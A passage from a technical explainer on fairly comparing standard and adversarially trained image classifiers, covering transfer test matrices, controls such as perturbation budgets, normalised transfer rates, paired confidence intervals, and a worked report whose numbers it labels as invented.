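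The CIFAR-10 networks all had standard training, so these figures do not show how well the method would work for a robust network. It would probably cover a smaller share of a robust network's pixel faults, because standard and robust classifiers are sensitive to very different pixel changes.

### Selecting on a standard classifier's errors or a robust one's

The experiment by Wang and colleagues on a matched pair of ResNet-50s shows that the selection can completely decide which network ranks higher. The table shows the results if a tester keeps only the tests, out of 500 for each network, that fooled the network they were made for.

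| Tests kept | Number of tests | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that fooled the standard network they were made for | 500 | 0% | 99.6% |
| Those that fooled the robust network they were made for | 161 | at least 82.6% | 0% |

The search against the robust network produced only 28 tests that fooled the standard one. Even if all 28 were among the 161, the standard network would label the other 133 correctly, which is 82.6% of the total.

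The first suite makes the robust network look almost perfect, and the second makes it look far worse than the standard one. Direct tests support neither impression, since they left the robust network with 67.8% accuracy and the standard one with 0%. The most useful information is the number of tests in each suite, 500 and 161, which a tester loses by keeping only the failures and reporting percentages.

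The four-way comparison by Awad and colleagues showed that the advantage extends beyond the network that supplied the tests. Adversarial training seems to make networks resemble one another, and Li found a similar resemblance among language models.

The bias is probably smaller for faults that have little to do with small pixel changes, because standard and robust classifiers share more of these faults. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared how much the accuracy of 89 models, including adversarially trained ResNets, depends on spurious features in each class. The models tended to have trouble with the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) used a robust classifier to find such features, then collected real photographs that contain the feature but not the object. These photographs also misled other classifiers trained only on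 ImageNet, so tests made using a robust classifier can also fool standard ones.

The same overlap may explain why the robust classifiers scored only 22% to 27% on the semantic tests in 2021. The source classifier scored 0%, but the difference is not evidence that adversarial training helped, because another standard classifier would probably have scored above zero too.

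## How should tests be run across standard and robust classifiers?

A fair comparison of a standard and a robust classifier requires tests made for each, and a record of both failed and successful searches.

### The source-by-receiver matrix

A full matrix meets both needs. The tester uses one set of seeds, searches from each seed for a failure of each classifier, and runs all the finished tests on all the classifiers. Each row holds the results of tests made for one classifier (the source), and each column holds the results of running tests on one classifier (the receiver). The diagonal cells hold the direct tests, where the source and receiver are the same.

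Cells in the same column are the easiest to compare, because they share a receiver and differ only in their tests. The diagonal cell should have the lowest accuracy in its column. If it doesn't, the direct search was too weak. Cells in the same row share their tests, but a tester who uses a row to rank receivers should leave out the source.

A full matrix quickly becomes large. For Awad and colleagues' 72 networks, it would have covered 72 × 72 = 5,184 pairs, which they judged too demanding to run and too hard to interpret. They ran a smaller set of pairs in which no network was both a source and a receiver, so their matrix has no diagonal. They measured direct robustness in separate runs on different selections of images, so it is hard to compare with the transfer results.

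The searches take most of the computation because they need many gradient calculations per test, whereas running a finished test takes one pass through a network. A tester who has already made direct tests for every classifier can therefore fill in the rest of the matrix with little extra computation.

Results can depend heavily on the source classifier. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used ten standard ImageNet classifiers as both sources and receivers, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. With the paper's best general-purpose search, the other nine classifiers averaged 33% accuracy on tests made for a ViT-B and 59% on tests made for an Inception v3. The paper therefore reports the average, best and worst results across sources.

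*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) gives a more extreme case, for classifiers that tell real media from manipulated media. With one attack, tests from a single source fooled a detector 7.21% of the time on average. Counting an input as a failure if any source's test worked, with either of two attacks, raised the average to 96.37%. This is an upper limit for an attacker who can't see the detector's answers, and so wouldn't know which test to use. Even so, a low average over sources is not evidence of robustness.

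Using several robust sources is safer than relying on the most robust one available, because *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* found no consistent link between a source's robustness and how well its tests transfer.

### Four controls on transferred tests

Wang and colleagues propose four controls, each of which guards against a particular misreading of a transferred failure:

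- **A small budget.** They use 4/255 for their main results, to limit general damage to the picture.
- **A chosen wrong label.** General damage can cause any wrong answer, but seldom a particular one.
- **The same architecture with different training.** Comparing a standard and a robust ResNet-50 keeps testers from attributing an effect of training to the architecture.
- **Only pictures that every classifier labels correctly before the change.** Otherwise, a receiver's ordinary errors count as transferred failures.

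They made tests for a standard ResNet-50 and ran them on three other standard classifiers (a ConvNeXt-B, a ViT-B and a Swin-B) to show how much the budget and the chosen label matter. The table gives the average share of tests that succeeded. All the methods except plain PGD were designed either to transfer or to make less visible changes that still transfer.

| Search method | Any wrong label, 16/255 | Any wrong label, 4/255 | Chosen label, 16/255 | Chosen label, 4/255 |
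|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |

The best average falls from 71.9% to 14.3% when the budget is cut from the usual 16/255 to 4/255. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger budget overstates how much weakness the classifiers share. The drop alone doesn't prove this, because a larger change in a shared direction would also do more harm. Plain PGD fooled the other classifiers only 6.2% of the time at 16/255, so a change of that size is not enough by itself.

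A tester can measure the general damage by adding random changes of the same size to the same pictures. A stricter version takes the change made for one picture and adds it to another, which preserves any pattern the search tends to produce.

The chosen-label results should also be reported with the direct success rates. With a budget of 16/255, OPS produced the chosen label on the source every time, but AWT did so only 13.6% of the time. AWT's 0.0% on the other classifiers is therefore weak evidence about transfer, because the search had already mostly failed on the source.

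A second benchmark suggests why the fourth control matters. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made tests for a standard ResNet-50 and counted any wrong answer from a receiver as a success. Against VGG-16, a standard network, a basic iterative search scored 36.5% and the strongest gradient-based method scored 95.3%. Against an adversarially trained classifier, the same two methods scored 39.7% and 47.6%. When success required the receiver to give a chosen label, all but one of the methods scored 0.3% or less against that classifier. The most likely explanation is that the adversarially trained classifier mislabels nearly 40% of these pictures even when they are unaltered.

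### What the clean-correct subset leaves out

Keeping only the pictures that every classifier labels correctly can remove much of the test set, including every picture that the robust classifier gets wrong. For example, if a standard classifier is 80% accurate on ordinary pictures and a robust one is 60% accurate, both are right on only 40% to 60% of the pictures, depending on how much their errors overlap.

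Both classifiers have 100% accuracy on the remaining pictures before any attack, so the comparison no longer shows how much adversarial training reduces accuracy. These pictures are also easier than average, and classifiers are harder to fool on pictures they classify confidently. Transfer rates on this subset may therefore be too low for pictures in general. Adding one weak classifier to the matrix shrinks the subset for all the others.

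Li, Guo and colleagues also kept only pictures that all their receivers classified correctly, 5,000 in total. But they report accuracy instead of success rates, partly so that other researchers can add receivers later without choosing the pictures again. The best solution is to report the matrix twice, once for the common subset and once for all the pictures, and to include each classifier's accuracy on the unaltered pictures both times.

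### Transfer relative to direct success

A transferred test may fail because the receiver doesn't share the source's weakness or because the receiver is hard to fool in any way. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues divide by the direct success rate:

normalised rate = (success rate of transferred tests) / (success rate of direct tests on the same receiver)

With PGD and a budget of 4/255, tests made for the robust ConvNeXt-B fooled the robust ResNet-50 on 6.8% of pictures, and direct tests fooled it on 32.2%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a normalised rate of 0.21. In the opposite direction, tests made for the ResNet-50 fooled the ConvNeXt-B on 1.4% of pictures and direct tests fooled it on 14.2%, a normalised rate of 0.10. The raw rates differ by a factor of almost five and the normalised rates by a factor of about two, so much of the raw difference arises because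 the ConvNeXt-B is harder to fool even with direct tests.

A weak direct search inflates the normalised rate by making its denominator smaller. When Wang and colleagues used OPS instead of PGD, the normalised rate from the ConvNeXt-B to the ResNet-50 rose from 0.21 to 8.8 / 13.4 = 0.66, but the number of successful transferred tests rose only from 34 to 44 out of 500. Most of the increase in the rate came from the denominator, since OPS is a much weaker direct search than PGD on this classifier. Dividing by the best direct result from any search gives 8.8 / 32.2 = 0.27, which is a fairer comparison with 0.21.

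The rate can exceed 1, which is another sign of a weak direct search. In one set of experiments with systems that answer questions about pictures, tests made with one robust encoder fooled another on 34.8% of inputs at 16/255, while tests made directly against the second encoder fooled it on 33.2%. The rate is unstable when direct tests rarely succeed. If direct tests fool a receiver on 2 pictures out of 500 and transferred tests on 1, the rate is 0.5, and one more transferred success would double it. Reports should therefore give the counts as well as the rate.

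The strength of a direct search depends on how much computation it uses. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) evaluates defences at several levels of effort by searching for the smallest change to each picture that fools the classifier. The results form a curve of accuracy against the size of the change, so the conclusion doesn't depend on one choice of ε.

### Equal treatment of sources and receivers

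Differences in how testers run the searches can look like differences between classifiers. Li, Guo and colleagues examined three search methods that average many gradients at each step (20 in one of them). Plain searches did better than all three when they used the same number of gradient calculations and similar random alterations to the picture. The extra computation had probably helped more than the ideas behind the methods. For a matrix, testers should therefore either give every source the same number of gradient calculations or continue each search until more steps no longer help.

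They chose each method's settings using 500 pictures left out of the final test, and checked their conclusions on 15 more receivers. This prevents a tester from choosing settings that happen to suit the test pictures or a few familiar networks.

They also prepared pictures the usual way for each receiver. A ResNet-50, for example, normally resizes a picture to 256 by 256 pixels and then uses the central 224 by 224. In one set of tests, average accuracy was 86.16% without these steps and 87.79% with them. Skipping them makes classifiers look slightly more vulnerable than they would be in use.

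Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend saving the tests as image files before running them. A search can change a pixel value by a fraction of a brightness level, but an ordinary image file stores only whole levels. An L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by about a third of a level, so saving the picture would erase the change. A format such as PNG stores the rounded values exactly, whereas JPEG compression changes them further.

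Recent versions of a widely used set of ResNets had stronger training and are more robust than earlier ones. Two networks called "standard ResNet-50" can therefore give different results, so testers should report exactly which weights they used.

### Shared training data and classes

Most transfer experiments use sources and receivers trained on the same classes and pictures. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, argue that this exaggerates the danger from an attacker who knows nothing about the receiver. They collected about two million pictures from the internet, trained their own sources on some of the classes, and used these sources to train a network that generates pixel perturbations. They then tested the perturbations on classifiers trained on ImageNet.

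With one group of four sources, the receivers' accuracy fell by 61% when the sources were trained on 14 classes and by 58% when they were trained on 24. It fell by 72% when the same four designs were trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using the same data as the receivers. Overlap in training seems to help the attacker, but the training images and the number of classes changed together, so we can't tell which matters more. The experiment also used only standard classifiers as sources and receivers.

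Whether shared training data is a problem depends on the purpose of the test. The standard and robust classifiers should learn from the same images if the test is meant to isolate the effect of adversarial training, because otherwise a difference in data could explain the result. A tester who wants to estimate what an outside attacker could do should add source classifiers trained on other data.

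### Extra rules for semantic tests

People should check the labels of the semantic tests by viewing pixel tests, semantic tests and unaltered seeds in random order, without knowing which is which or how any classifier answered. If a test no longer matches its label, the tester should remove its seed from every cell of the matrix, because removing only that test would leave the cells with different pictures, some easier than others. This rule removes the seeds that changed most, so the report should say how many were removed. If checking every picture is too expensive, the sample should include enough failing tests to estimate separately how many of them are valid.

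Every classifier should also label the unaltered seeds. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) includes this control by applying changes such as blur, brightness and zoom at severity levels from 0 to 5, where level 0 leaves the picture unaltered. For tests made with a generator, the equivalent of level 0 is the generated seed, not a photograph of the same class. A second control changes the generator's activations at random, by the same amount as the search did, to show how much accuracy a classifier loses when the changes aren't chosen to fool it.

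Severity levels can also help match the sizes of pixel and semantic changes, but only if they use a common scale. Arif and colleagues set the levels separately for each kind of change, so level 3 blur may not alter a picture as much as level 3 zoom. A tester could instead define each level by its pixel distance from the seed and search for both kinds of failure at each distance.

### An interval for a paired difference

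Each accuracy in the matrix is an estimate from a limited number of pictures. If the true accuracy is r and there are N pictures, the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/N). The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, but it is unreliable when r is close to 0 or 1. Arif and colleagues give a condition for using this approximation:

N > 9 × max( (1 − r)/r, r/(1 − r) )

Wang and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 correctly labelled 99.6% of the PGD tests made for its standard counterpart. At that accuracy, the normal approximation requires more than 2,241 pictures, and they had 500. The Wilson interval, which suits rare events, puts the failure rate between about 0.1% and 1.4%.

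To compare pixel and semantic tests, the tester should make both from the same seeds and look at the results in pairs. Let b be the number of seeds for which the robust classifier gets only the pixel test right, and c the number for which it gets only the semantic test right. With n seeds, the difference in accuracy and its standard error are

d = (b − c)/n

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If the classifier gets both of a seed's tests right or both wrong, that seed doesn't affect the difference, but it still counts towards n. Pairing usually narrows the interval, because a picture that is hard to recognise tends to lower accuracy on both kinds of test.

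### A worked report with invented numbers

Suppose a tester compares a standard and a robust classifier with the same architecture and training data. All the numbers in this example are invented. The tester starts with 1,250 generated seeds that both classifiers label correctly, then removes 250 because people found that at least one test made from each of them no longer fit the seed's label. Every change to a seed has an L2 size of about 10. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 1,000.

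| Pictures | Standard classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered seeds | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Random pixel changes | 980 | 990 |
| Random semantic changes | 940 | 930 |
| Pixel tests made for the standard classifier | 0 (direct) | 900 |
| Pixel tests made for the robust classifier | 820 | 400 (direct) |
| Semantic tests made for the standard classifier | 50 (direct) | 700 |
| Semantic tests made for the robust classifier | 640 | 300 (direct) |

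Each result supports a limited claim:

| Result (invented) | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Both classifiers, unaltered seeds: 1,000 | They start level on these seeds. Their accuracy on ordinary pictures needs a separate test. |
| Standard classifier, random changes: 980 pixel, 940 semantic | Changes of this size do little harm without a search. |
| Robust classifier, random changes: 990 pixel, 930 semantic | Semantic changes of this size do more general damage to it than pixel changes do. |
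| Standard classifier, direct tests: 0 pixel, 50 semantic | It has failures of both kinds close to almost every seed. |
| Robust classifier, direct pixel tests: 400 | Its accuracy under the worst pixel change of this size is at most 40% on these seeds. |
| Robust classifier, direct semantic tests: 300 | Its accuracy under the worst semantic change that this generator can make at this size is at most 30%. |
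| Robust classifier, pixel tests made for the standard one: 900 | Few of the standard classifier's pixel failures carry over. This is not a robustness of 90%. |
| Robust classifier, semantic tests made for the standard one: 700 | More of the semantic failures carry over, but most do not. |
| Standard classifier, tests made for the robust one: 820 pixel, 640 semantic | Some of the robust classifier's failures of each kind also affect the standard one. |

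On the tests made for the standard classifier, the robust classifier is 20 points more accurate against pixel changes than against semantic changes. If, out of 1,000 seeds, it got only the pixel test right for 240 and only the semantic test right for 40, the difference in accuracy is d = (240 − 40)/1,000 = 0.20. The standard error is √(280 − 200²/1,000)/1,000 = 0.0155, so the 95% interval runs from 17 to 23 points.

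Random changes already produce a gap of 6 points, so about 14 points are left to attribute to the searches. The tester would put an interval on that figure by calculating the corrected difference for each seed and using the spread of those 1,000 values.

In the direct tests, adversarial training raised accuracy from 0% to 40% on pixel changes and from 5% to 30% on semantic ones. The tester can therefore claim that pixel failures carry over less often than semantic failures, but not that the two kinds come from separate faults.

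The interval from 17 to 23 points accounts only for the choice of seeds. It applies to these two networks, and another pair trained the same way might give a different gap. Suppose the tester trains five pairs and finds gaps of 12, 17, 20, 24 and 27 points. The average is still 20, but its 95% interval over such pairs runs from about 13 to 27 points, more than twice as wide. A claim about adversarial training in general should use the wider interval.
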